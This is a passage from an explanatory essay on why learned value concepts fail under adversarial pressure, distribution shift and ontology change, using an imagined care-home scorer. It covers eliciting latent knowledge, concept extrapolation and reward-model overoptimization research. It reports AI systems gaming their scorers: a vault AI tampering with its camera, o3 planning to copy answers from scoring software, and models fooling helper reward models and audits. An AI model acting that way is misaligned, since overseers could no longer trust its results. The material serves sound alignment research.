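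Studies from 2026 support a more limited version, though much depends on how one measures similarity. One method finds the inputs, say ten, that each of two networks represents as most similar to a given input, and counts how many appear on both lists. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) credits *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) with showing that this kind of agreement is robust, and argues that networks converge on relations between inputs, such as which are close to which, and not on the exact geometry.

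Another measure, CKA, compares the whole pattern of similarities across a set of inputs and scores a perfect match as 1. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) used it on language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Trained models scored 0.612, and models with random weights scored 0.864. Much of the resemblance must therefore come from the models' shared design, and by this measure training made the models less alike. The paper concludes that language models converge in how they represent their inputs but not in how they reason about them.

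*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) also found that design matters. By CKA, three models of the usual design were more similar to one another than to FLAN-T5, which processes text differently, but the nearest-neighbor measure did not show this split. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) states that there is also no consensus on what the networks would be converging to.

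Agreement about neighbors is encouraging for carrying values over, since V mostly has to treat similar residents similarly. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) describes recent methods that translate between two networks' representations using only their internal geometry and no shared inputs, and applies the same idea to brain data. The care home could use such a method to reconnect V after an upgrade.

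But two networks can agree about ordinary records and still disagree about the sedated woman. They can also agree because they share a mistake, as when several image classifiers misclassify the same altered picture. Most large models learn from much the same human text and photographs, so their similarity is weak evidence about a system that learns mainly from its own experience. The comparisons also measure how networks represent text and images in general, which falls well short of showing that two networks have the same concept of wellbeing.

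### Getting the translation out of a network

If a network does represent what people care about, someone still has to extract it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies this problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences look good only because they replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the AI must in some sense represent the tampering, so Christiano and colleagues want to train a "reporter", an added part of the network that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault.

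People can supply correct answers only for cases they understand, and two different reporters fit all of those cases. The direct translator converts the AI's concepts into human ones. If the AI keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they lie inside the vault. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe. The two give different answers only when the video would fool a person, and the training set contains no such cases. If the human labelers make mistakes, the simulator fits the training data better than the translator does, because it reproduces those mistakes.

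Christiano and colleagues propose training methods meant to favor the translator, then look for a case that defeats each one. One idea is to give people whatever model of the world predicts best, so that they can label the difficult cases too. In the worst case this fails because of an ontology mismatch. The best model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", so people who adopted it could no longer answer the question.

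Another idea is to penalize complicated reporters. The simulator has to model a whole person, while the translator only has to define each human concept in the AI's terms. But those definitions get longer as the AI's ontology moves away from ours, from solid objects to molecules, atoms and fields, while the simulator stays the same size. If the two ontologies differ enough, the penalty favors the simulator. Penalizing computing time looked more promising, because the translator can reuse work the AI has already done. Christiano and colleagues left open whether suitable training data could make that advantage decisive.

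They consider a change of fundamental physics a useful illustration but an unlikely form of mismatch. They worry more about "messy" mismatches, in which some of a network's reasoning uses terms that people wouldn't recognize as concepts at all. Natural latents could help most with these, if they give a reason to expect that the network has a variable for the diamond. But the theorem doesn't limit how long that variable's definition might be.

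The vault problem deliberately includes only questions with clear answers. In the care home, a direct translator would reveal bedsores that a manager had concealed with a cheerful note. It could also report that the sedated woman's nerves were signaling strongly and that she felt little distress. If someone then asked whether she was comfortable, the translator would have no settled human concept of comfort to translate into.

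### Generating several meanings and asking

Armstrong proposes concept extrapolation for such cases, which means extending a concept beyond the situations that defined it while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death, which people once defined as the heart stopping. A police AI with that definition would arrest heart-transplant surgeons. The old definition worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always went together. When surgeons became able to stop a heart without the other two following, doctors generally adopted a definition based on the brain.

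In episode 18 of AXRP, Armstrong places all such changes on a continuum, from a car painted a new color, which is obviously still a car, to a new ontology in which it may be unclear what to do. A concept may have one obvious successor or several. The old idea of temperature, for instance, led to both a quantity in physics and the study of how warm people feel. Armstrong wants an AI to notice when features that used to agree no longer do, generate several candidate extensions of its goal, and ask a person which one is right.

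An experiment with handwritten digits showed where candidate extensions come from. Each training image has one digit above another, either two zeros labeled "zero" or two ones labeled "one". People see two possible rules, using the top digit or the bottom digit, but the upper left curve of the top digit would work just as well, as would hundreds of other fragments. Unlabeled images with a zero above a one, or a one above a zero, make the top and bottom digits the useful candidates. If those images had mixed the left and right halves of digits instead, the halves would have become the candidates. Armstrong concluded that new data, or a new world model, determines which of the many possible extensions are worth considering.

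Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, published a numerical benchmark for the experiment with smiling faces in 2022, in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. In the labeled images, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written on it and every unsmiling face has "SAD". In a second, unlabeled set, the word and the expression sometimes conflict. An algorithm has to produce two classifiers from these two sets, one for expressions and one for words, without being told which images contain a conflict. A person can then choose between the classifiers by answering a single question.

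Two classifiers that both read the word would average 75%, since one would always be right and the other would be right half the time. Aligned AI's method scored 92.5% when 10% of the unlabeled images contained conflicts, and averaged 90.3% across conflict rates from 0 to 30%. An earlier method, DivDis, tended to work best when about half the images contained conflicts, so Aligned AI's method improved on it by needing fewer.

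Other work from those years supports the same conclusion. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) describes training several models to fit the same labels but disagree on unlabeled data. This method found useful features even when a misleading one matched the label perfectly, while the earlier methods it was compared with all failed under that condition. *CoinRun* (2023) applied a method from Armstrong's group to the game in which an agent had run to the right instead of to the coin, and described success in one test environment as a good start. More recent work on language models has tended to choose among candidate values in advance. For example, Li and colleagues used documents about a model's intended behavior to control what it learned from ambiguous examples.

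The smiling-faces benchmark made the problem easier in some ways. Its designers had decided that there were exactly two classifiers to find, and one commenter noted that an algorithm could sort the images into four clusters and build both classifiers from those. Another commenter asked what would stop people from cropping the images to separate the face from the word. The reply was that this would be cheating, because it uses a person's knowledge of which features matter.

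The weight on pain signals can vary continuously, and each weight gives a different candidate for comfort, so a single question can't settle which one to use. Even if the nurses rank the painkiller first, the sedative second and no treatment last, any weight between 0.4 and 0.8 fits that ranking, and the choice within that range could change how another treatment ranks. If they judge a week of sedation differently from one night, no single weight describes their view.

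The method also needs an input in which the difference is visible. Every picture in the benchmark showed both a face and a word, but the care home's old records had only "comfort". *The Specification Trap* (2025) describes a similar split in "transparency". An AI might learn to value transparency as giving clear explanations of its reasoning, before anyone distinguished real explanations from ones it had made up. The paper argues that retraining on new preference data can't repair this, because people state their preferences in the old vocabulary. The argument holds for old labels but seems too strong as a general claim, since people can judge new cases once somebody points out the distinction.

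### People who revise their own world models

People revise their ontologies too, often without much effect on what they want. A course in quantum mechanics overturns much of what physics students believed about matter, but it doesn't usually change their taste in art or end their interest in sex. But people who stop believing in an all-powerful, benevolent God sometimes change their goals.

Wentworth and Lorell's conditions suggest why the cases differ. Quantum mechanics makes practically the same predictions as everyday thinking about paintings and friends, so those concepts can carry over. If someone wants above all to do God's will, her goal refers to a latent variable that, like the happiness of ghosts, has no counterpart in a new model without God. Her wish for her children to be healthy refers to something in both models. The size of a revision, as a physicist would judge it, is therefore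 a poor guide to its effect on values, which depends on whether the revision removes or splits something they refer to.

The students are weaker evidence about AI than they first appear, because they keep their old ontology. A student who uses quantum mechanics in the laboratory still chooses friends using her old concepts. If engineers replace the representation that V reads, V can't fall back on the old one unless they keep a copy. Hunger and pain also work the same way whatever a person believes about atoms, whereas V's only input is the record.

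The students show that a deep revision of physics need not change values by itself. A physics course doesn't make anyone vastly more intelligent, though, and a large enough gain in intelligence may bring many more revisions, including some that change goals. But if values did change after such a gain, the cause could be something other than the new ontology.

Armstrong's favorite example of a successful extension comes from the American Declaration of Independence, which says that all men are created equal. Its signers did not intend to give women the vote, yet a fairly direct line leads from that sentence to women's suffrage. Most people today regard this as the same value, better understood, but they already hold the extended version. Some of the signers would have said that the original value had been replaced.

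## Whether the three kinds are distinct

The sedated woman was an example of a concept that splits, but one could also describe her case as a kind of record missing from training, or as the product of a planner's search for high scores. If all three descriptions fit the same bad score, dividing brittleness into adversarial, distributional and ontological kinds may be only a choice of words. One argument for merging the kinds is that adversarial examples are just the worst case of distribution shift. Another is that an ordinary shift and a change of ontology differ only in degree.

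### Adversarial examples as the worst distribution shift

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued that image classifiers learn patterns that predict well but break easily. Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks replied that this was a special case of a known problem, in which models rely on superficial correlations in their training data and fail when those correlations change. Fog may change them by accident, while an adversary looks for the most harmful change. Their evidence included models trained and tested on photographs filtered to keep only the finest detail. The photographs looked plain gray to people, but the models classified half of them correctly among a thousand classes. A model can therefore depend on patterns that people can't see even when there is no adversary.

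The mathematics supports them. Suppose an adversary alters every training example as harmfully as the permitted set S allows. The altered examples have a distribution of their own. Let P be the training distribution, and let Q stand for any distribution that someone could produce from P by changing each input within its permitted set. Then

E_P[max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)] = max over Q of E_Q[L(θ, x, y)].

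The left side is the worst-case loss that adversarial training minimizes, and the right side is the average loss under the worst distribution shift that S can produce. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) notes that adversarial training is a special case of distributionally robust optimization, which prepares a model for the worst of a set of distributions. Here the set contains the distributions within a certain Wasserstein distance of the training data. That distance measures how far one has to move the examples in one distribution to turn it into another. If the care-home manager rewords all eighty notes, V faces a shifted distribution and is distributionally brittle relative to that shift.

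But the equation covers only the shifts that S can produce, and rewording notes can't produce the shift to a hip ward. To cover the ward, S would have to change the distance walked while keeping the label the same, so the engineer would need to know beforehand that the distance walked can change without a change in wellbeing. This protection would also make V less accurate for ordinary residents. If V has to be right whatever the distance walked, it can't use the walking cue and must rely on the sounder judgment from pain, appetite and the nurse's note, which is right in 96% of cases instead of 98%. With eighty ordinary residents, that means 3.2 wrong scores each morning instead of 1.6, whether or not a hip ward ever opens.

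*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) makes the same point in general terms. This disadvantage disappears if the real shift is in the worst-case direction, but it often isn't. Random changes mostly cancel out, as they did in the score with 1,000 small weights, so ordinary shifts do damage when they are large or happen to affect a cue the model relies on.

Gilmer and Hendrycks supplied good evidence that adversarial and distributional brittleness need different repairs. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on foggy pictures from 85.7% to 55.3%, although it should have helped if fog were just a milder attack. They concluded that researchers had focused on too narrow a set of changes. However, *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) finds that adversarial perturbations can also improve robustness to distributional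 shift, depending on how easily the features separate the classes and how strong the spurious correlation is. The two kinds of brittleness often share a cause, but repairing one can improve or worsen the other.

### A repainted car and a new physics

Armstrong places changes on a continuum, from a repainted car to a new ontology. This depends on the claim, made in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, that the formal account of splintering covers even the smallest changes. A car in an unfamiliar color adds an environment to the old model, while relativity also changes features such as mass. In both cases, one can ask how the old concept should extend to the new model.

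Adversarial examples can belong to the same continuum. *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* retells the story that Plato defined humans as featherless bipeds and Diogenes answered by presenting a plucked chicken. Plato's definition was good enough to pick out humans in Athens until Diogenes made something that Athens didn't normally contain. The essay gives a similar example of a factory with a target for the weight of its nails. Its managers can meet the target by making each nail heavier, which both creates adversarial examples and moves the factory into a new environment.

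A commenter on Armstrong's account of splintering objected with an example. Engineers train a classifier on correctly labeled pictures of black cats and white dogs, and it learns to tell them apart by color. When they then show it white cats and black dogs, it is far outside its training distribution but still uses the same features and probabilities. The commenter concluded that a distribution shift happens to a classifier, whereas splintering is something a learning system does to itself.

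Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since lessons about one situation might apply to the other. The commenter replied that the two call for different kinds of prevention. Engineers can guard against a shift by improving the system's surroundings or teaching it to detect unfamiliar inputs, whereas guarding against splintering involves changing the learning system so that dangerous updates become less likely. The commenter agreed that once an agent is in trouble, the options, such as switching it off, may be much the same.

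The commenter also conceded that any system can be described as having fixed features if every change is counted as a change in probabilities. If the features are pixels, even a new theory of physics only changes the probabilities the system assigns to them. The distinction therefore seems to depend on how the system is described. It is less arbitrary for a value concept, which has a definite input. The input to V is the fields of a record, and an upgrade that replaces "comfort" with two variables changes those fields, however the rest of the system is described.

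*The Specification Trap* responds differently to the argument that the kinds form a continuum. It describes distribution shift as a statistical problem that retraining can in principle correct, and argues that the categories in which people express values can also change their meaning. One of its examples is an assistant that has learned to get a user's explicit approval before doing anything consequential. As the assistant becomes part of people's lives and builds emotional rapport with them, users approve things they would otherwise have refused. Explicit approval then no longer means that the user's choice was free of manipulation. The paper calls this a new ethical category that did not exist when developers wrote the rule.

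The distinction between meaning and frequency is sound, but the example is a weak one. Courts have long set aside gifts made under undue influence, so a labeler could have judged a description of an assistant that exploits a user's trust. For that labeler, the meaning of consent didn't change, and the training examples left out a case it already covered. Telling whether a concept has changed or the examples were incomplete requires asking whether labelers could have judged the new case beforehand.

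### Four questions to ask about a failure

These disputes mix up several facts about a failure that are easier to judge separately:

1. Did someone or something select the input because it causes an error?
2. Did the mix of inputs change?
3. Did the model's own terms change, so that the value concept reads a different input?
4. Is there a correct answer that more labels would supply?

| Case | Selected for failure | Mix changed | Terms changed | Correct answer exists |
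|---|---|---|---|---|
| A note reworded to hide bedsores | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A new hip ward | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Wishes" divided into past and present | No | No | Yes | Doubtful |
| Two numbers swapped inside the world model | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| An AI learns to rewrite captions | Partly | Yes | Depends on its old model | Yes |
| An AI executive's teddy bears | Partly | Yes | Probably | Only in part |

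The bedsores, the hip ward and the divided wishes are pure cases of adversarial, distributional and ontological brittleness, respectively. Any nurse who examines the resident with bedsores can give the right label. Nobody chose the hip patients to make V fail, and training V on labels from their ward would correct its errors. When the better model of dementia divides "wishes", the eighty residents and what they want stay the same, and only the model changes. More labels may not help in that case, because people who understand the illness equally well can disagree about whether a woman's former wishes outrank her present ones.

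New terms don't always leave a value undefined. In the earlier example of the swapped numbers, the agent's reward function misread its updated world model, although a correct translation existed. A value can also be undefined when the model's terms stay the same. Gaziv and colleagues altered photographs until most viewers reported a different animal. The correct label could be the animal that was photographed, the one people see in a fifth of a second, or the one they would report after a long look.

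The questions about selection, mix and terms concern how a failure came about, while the one about labels is about whether any standard exists for calling it a failure. The answers can combine in up to sixteen ways, and the definitions of the three kinds cover only the simplest combinations. Like ice, speed and worn brakes in road accidents, the three kinds are distinct and call for different precautions, but a single failure can involve all of them.

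### A new power breaks an old correlation

Armstrong's example of smiling faces shows how the causes can mix. Suppose an AI earns reward for images labeled happy and has seen only captions that match the expressions. It then gains the ability to change the captions on the images it produces. If it has been pursuing the caption all along, it can now put "happy" on an unsmiling face.

One could say that a correlation broke, as in the hip ward, except that here the AI broke it, or that the AI now distinguishes the caption from the expression, which it used to treat as one thing. Armstrong told AXRP that gaining capabilities and gaining knowledge about the world are both good ways to model what happened to the AI. Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, a colleague at Aligned AI, explained that such cases allow several descriptions because most labels refer to a bundle of correlated features rather than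 a fundamental concept, so whatever breaks the correlation also breaks the label.

Still, whether the AI's terms changed can have a definite answer. They did not change if its old model already had separate variables for caption and expression that always happened to agree, but they did if it had a single variable for both, as the old records had for comfort. It is less clear whether the input was selected for failure. The AI looks for high reward and not for errors as such, but a false caption attracts it because the reward is undeserved.

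The care home would face the same mixture if it let the planner order drugs. Nurses might seldom have used sedatives, so calm residents were nearly always free of pain. Letting the planner order sedatives would change how often residents are calm but in pain, and its model might have to distinguish calm from freedom from pain for the first time. Armstrong regards capability gains in general as changes to the world model, usually improvements. If that is right, mixed cases should become common as systems become more capable.

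### A search reaches cases that nobody has judged

Armstrong's *Beyond the human training distribution* imagines an AI chief executive that has learned from good and bad business decisions and their effects on the share price. The AI then finds a plan unlike any of those decisions, and everything that follows is part of it. The company starts making semi-sentient teddy bears, partly from cloned human brain tissue, and distributes prototypes at the shareholders' meeting. The public reacts badly, the government bans further production, and the company closes. This leaves the shareholders with the only such bears, which bring them prestige and are excellent at managing their social media accounts.

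Share price and benefit to shareholders used to go together, but the plan in this story destroys the share price and still benefits shareholders. One can assess that result by estimating what the bears are worth to their owners and comparing it with the loss. It is much harder to say whether making the bears was wrong. Armstrong expects most people to want more time and more information, for example about whether the bears can suffer. They can draw on their views about pets, servants and the use of human tissue, but their conclusion may depend on which comparison they think of first.

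The AI was searching for plans that would benefit shareholders. It found a gap in human morality without looking for one, because a wide search over plans covers many situations that nobody has thought about. Philosophers search for such gaps on purpose. In the trolley problem, for instance, "don't murder" conflicts with "do as much good as you can", though the two rules usually agree in ordinary life. Knowing whether an input was selected to cause trouble is therefore not enough to determine whether it has a correct answer.

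Collecting labels may not produce one either, because the order of the cases can matter. *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* describes someone who has seen only small black dogs and then meets wolves and Saint Bernards. She may decide that they are all dogs, and when she later extends this wider concept to every other animal, she ends up with a category of dogs and wolves. If she had met all the animals at once, her category would have contained only dogs. A commenter found the dog example unconvincing but the general point plausible. In the care home, nurses who first judge one quiet night under sedation might call it comfortable and then extend the word to a whole sedated week, while nurses who start with the week might not call either comfortable.

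### Human values as the hard case

Asking whether more labels would help assumes that the people supplying them can judge the case. In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, questioned this assumption. Machine-learning systems are vulnerable to adversarial examples and fail under distribution shift, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be exempt. On this view, people may judge sensibly only within a small region of possible situations, and badly outside it.

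Even a well-meaning AI could take people outside that region by giving them new powers faster than their moral ideas can develop. While trying to find out what someone most wants, it could in effect search for options that exploit her, such as a more addictive video game. It might also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

One respondent thought the analogy was weaker than it seems, because people can reason explicitly and notice when an intuition is misleading them. Explicit reasoning has also worked in environments very different from those in which humans evolved. Dai accepted that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but pointed out that both can be wrong in the same direction, as when people reason toward what they already want to believe. Cults and conspiracy theories may be examples of people exploiting such errors in others, and an AI could search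 for these errors much harder.

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) looked for adversarial examples in a monkey's brain. They recorded activity at 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. They couldn't calculate the most damaging alteration to a picture directly, as one can for an artificial network, so they fitted a network to the recordings and designed alterations that would fool it. They then showed the monkey the altered pictures and used its responses to improve the network over six days. They measured sensitivity as the largest change in a site's response divided by that site's normal variation across unaltered pictures.

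The brain sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary image network, but slightly more sensitive than units in two networks that had undergone adversarial training. The sites may be more sensitive than measured, because the attacks relied on an imperfect model of them. One site normally responded strongly to pressure gauges and weakly to dogs, but a slightly altered picture of a dog produced as strong a response as a gauge.

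The experiment by Guo and colleagues doesn't support one online writer's inference that human concepts such as "good" are probably about as easy to fool as the hardened networks. The writer reasoned that similar brain tissue handles both vision and abstract thought. But Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) point out in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)* that a system can be robust even if its individual neurons aren't, so the recordings don't show how robust primate vision is as a whole. For example, if a later stage of the brain averaged 1,000 equally active sites, doubling the response of one site would change the average by only 0.1%. An attack that pushed all the sites in the same direction could change the average much more, but Guo and colleagues designed their alterations for one site at a time and didn't test what the monkey recognized.

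They did not determine whether recognition itself is fragile or some other mechanism corrects the errors. The later experiment by Gaziv and colleagues suggests that human recognition is somewhat fragile, at least at a glance. Neither experiment tested values, and neither can show whether people have values about situations they have never considered.

A more basic objection to Dai is that a value system can't be mistaken about itself. A classifier is wrong when it disagrees with the facts or with people, but a person's values are the standard for what she values. Faced with two completely alien situations, she might be indifferent. If someone then persuades her to prefer one of them, perhaps she has learned a fact without changing her values. Dai replied that values apply to people's mental models of situations, not directly to physical reality. If a situation is too alien to model, any preference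 about it would be close to random, more like one caused by cosmic rays hitting the brain than one learned in childhood.

Dai makes two claims, and the objection affects them differently. The first is that people's values are fallible. A donor who learns that her charity achieves nothing will usually say she made a mistake, because her first reaction fell short of her own considered judgment. The objection doesn't apply to this case. The second claim is that people's values are partial. If careful reflection leads her to different conclusions depending on which argument comes first, as it might with the teddy bears, her considered judgment no longer provides a single standard. The objection is right that "mistaken" is the wrong word here, but it doesn't follow that her values give an answer.

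Another commenter argued that if people can never recognize the situations in which their values misfire, nobody can solve the problem, and if they can, their complete values never misfired. But people often recognize such situations too late. After a persuasive presentation, a daughter might agree to keep her mother sedated for a week and regret it a month later. An AI that collected labels during that week would learn that she approved.

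## What happens when the AI itself searches for high scores

Unlike the manager who rewords a nurse's note, the planner isn't trying to make V wrong. It compares ten thousand care plans and carries out the one with the highest score, and nobody involved wants to harm the residents. Adversarial brittleness still matters here if searching for high scores tends to find plans that V overrates.

### Aiming at errors and running into them

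Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the law into four types in 2018, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, applied the types to learned scorers. In the care home they look like this:

- Regressional: the score contains noise, so choosing the highest scores also means choosing lucky noise. Some nurses give lower pain ratings than others, and a plan may score well because it puts them on duty.
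- Extremal: the search leaves the range in which the score and the true value went together. More sleep was a good sign in the old records, where nobody slept more than ten hours, and the planner finds a plan that produces twenty.
- Causal: the score relies on something that accompanies wellbeing without producing it. Cheerful residents get more visitors, so the planner brings in strangers by bus.
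- Adversarial: someone or something manipulates the score on purpose, as the manager does.

A plan's score V is the sum of its true worth U and an error, V − U. An adversary looks for plans with a large error, while an optimizer looks for plans with a high score. A point of error raises the score as much as a point of true worth, so the optimizer ends up with whichever is easier to get.

One participant in the debate over fragile value saw some hope in this difference. Adversarial examples prove that some terrible inputs get high scores, but perhaps only a process that aims at such inputs has a real chance of finding them. Whether that's so depends on how common and how large the errors are, and on how many options the optimizer considers.

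### How often a search meets an overrated plan

Suppose V badly overrates one plan in 1,000. Someone who carries out a plan drawn at random has a 99.9% chance of avoiding the overrated ones. A planner that scores n plans has a 0.999ⁿ chance of avoiding them all, which is 90% for 100 plans, about 50% for 693 and 0.005% for 10,000. On average, ten of those 10,000 plans are overrated.

Finding an overrated plan does no harm unless it outscores every good plan. If V gives 0.6 to a plan worth 0.1, that plan still loses to a good plan that scores 0.9. So the size of V's errors matters as well as their number.

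To see how, let U vary between plans according to a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let the score be U + E, where the error E is independent of U. If E has the same normal distribution as U, then on average half of the selected plan's score is real. Gao and colleagues give the general rule, in which the real share is

Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(E)),

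where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The best-scoring of 10,000 plans has a score of about 5.4 and a true worth of about 2.7. A perfect scorer would have found a plan worth 3.9. The chosen plan delivers only half of what its score promised, but it is still far better than a random one, and searching longer always helps.

Now suppose the errors have a heavy tail, where E exceeds t with probability 1/t² for any t of at least 1. One plan in 100 then has an error above 10, and one in 10,000 has an error above 100, while true worth almost never exceeds 4. The top-scoring plan among 10,000 is nearly always the one with the largest error, and its true worth is hardly better than that of a plan picked at random.

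| Plans compared | True worth of the top scorer, normal errors | True worth of the top scorer, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.003 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the gain is greatest when the planner compares only five to ten plans, and further search eliminates it. The gain never drops below zero, because these errors are unrelated to the plans' true worth. Search does harm when whatever raises the score also does damage. For example, sedating a resident raises the score by keeping the resident quiet, but it also harms them.

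V's scores can't exceed 1, which limits its errors, but much the same happens if a few nearly worthless plans score 0.99 and no good plan scores above 0.95. The table also assumes that the planner draws candidates at random. A planner that follows V's slope uphill can reach rare errors much sooner, for the same reasons that errors are easy to find in high dimensions.

### Experiments with over-optimized reward models

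Gao and colleagues measured what happens with real reward models. Asking people to judge every output would have cost too much, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. The gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The team trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its outputs.

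The experiments optimized for the proxy score using reinforcement learning and best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

As a measure of optimization pressure they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, here a measure of how far the optimized system's answers have moved from those of the original. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

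R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The team chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Normally distributed errors can't produce such a curve, because with them the true score always rises with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the fall was gentler. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

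A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, so the larger model didn't exploit the proxy any faster. Gao and colleagues warned against extrapolating from this result because their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately. Current models are capable of it, as o3 showed when it planned to copy its answer from the scoring software.

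Some later methods train the language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, but they also over-optimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts are used as the gold score. Less capable models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in reinforcement learning, direct methods and selection among finished outputs. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round brings a smaller improvement.

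None of this tells a developer how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose an answer. With M comparisons in the training data and a limit of K on the divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K).

Their theoretical model is close to the example with normal errors. Every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed quality, and a comparison gives information only about the two answers compared. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, so the most anyone can do is find the best of those, which lies at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average. A system that stays within a divergence of K can also gain at most √(2K) standard deviations. The lower of the two limits applies.

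More data therefore increases the maximum possible gain very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises that maximum by only about 41%. The permitted divergence should also grow like log M, since a smaller limit wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimization. For best-of-n, the number of candidates should grow roughly in line with the number of relevant comparisons.

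Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and used up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains, and it held up with noisy labels and across model sizes and optimization methods. The fit is surprisingly close, given that the theory assumes nothing learned about one answer carries over to another.

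In both sets of experiments, the gold model's scores define which answers are good. Real human judges can prefer an answer that only looks right, and optimization will exploit that error too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out this source of over-optimization, so the true decline could begin earlier than their curves show.

### Would the most face-like image look like a face?

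The dispute over faces concerns the same difference between ordinary and selected cases. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) pointed to a website of computer-generated portraits, almost all of which look like normal people, though one showed a face made of neon green goo. Grace argued that if an AI learned a person's values as well as networks have learned faces, it might carry them out better than the person does.

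Nate Soares replied that the relevant picture is the one the network rates as most face-like, and that he would be impressed when that one looked human. A defender of Grace answered that setting a generator's random inputs to zero produces its most probable face, which looks ordinary. But the most probable example of something is usually not the best. The essay of a given length to which a language model assigns the highest probability may be a single word repeated. Someone who wants an excellent essay needs a scorer that is still accurate for the essays it rates highest.

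The evidence favors Soares on the narrow question about scorers. When researchers adjust an image to activate a network as strongly as possible, they tend to get noise and repeating patterns. In the experiments by Salvatore and colleagues, for example, this produced static that networks confidently classified as cats.

In image generation, a classifier can steer toward the requested content while the generator keeps the picture realistic. Grace's defender thought that AI systems could plan this way, using a model of realistic futures and a learned scorer that engineers improve together. A critic agreed that the generator prevents nightmarish pictures, but attributed this to the many faces in its training data. If engineers trained a generator on every kind of image except faces and then steered it with a face classifier, the critic predicted, they would struggle to get a normal face. That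 experiment would be a fairer test of how the method would handle plans unlike anything people have tried.

The two sides have different uses of a value concept in mind. Grace's comparison fits a system that imitates good examples, such as one that drafts care plans like those of experienced nurses. Soares's objection applies to a system that searches for the plan with the highest V. Even if both systems had learned from the same nurses, the imitating system could write excellent plans while the searching system still chose the sedative.

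### Helpers exploited by the systems they train

FAR AI, a research nonprofit, applied this concern to alignment methods in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Most such methods train or check a main model using a helper model, such as a reward model or an AI that points out flaws in another AI's answers. If training rewards the main model for the helper's approval, it also rewards any output that fools the helper. This can happen even if the main model has no hostile intentions, because the ordinary training algorithm searches for outputs that score well.

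The essay argues that such a search can take little compute. In FAR AI's attacks on KataGo, an adversary trained from scratch won decisively after as little as 0.3% of its victim's training time, or 6% against a version hardened against attack. Reward models for language also gave high scores to gibberish, so developers had to penalize the main model for straying too far from its original way of writing.

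The severity of the risk depends on how well the main model can fool the helper and whether it gains by doing so. The essay rates the risk as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model and for methods in which people use AI helpers to judge another AI. It rates the risk as low to medium for imitation of human examples. A model trained to match examples gains nothing by fooling anyone, but it also won't get far beyond human performance.

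Tools that only audit a finished model get the same rating, because the developer doesn't train the model on their results. But a developer who has spent a fortune on a model is unlikely to discard it after one failed audit. If the developer keeps adjusting the training and repeating the audit without fixing the underlying fault, they are unintentionally searching for the audit's errors. If the audit wrongly passes one bad model in twenty, the chance that a bad model passes within twenty audits is 64%.

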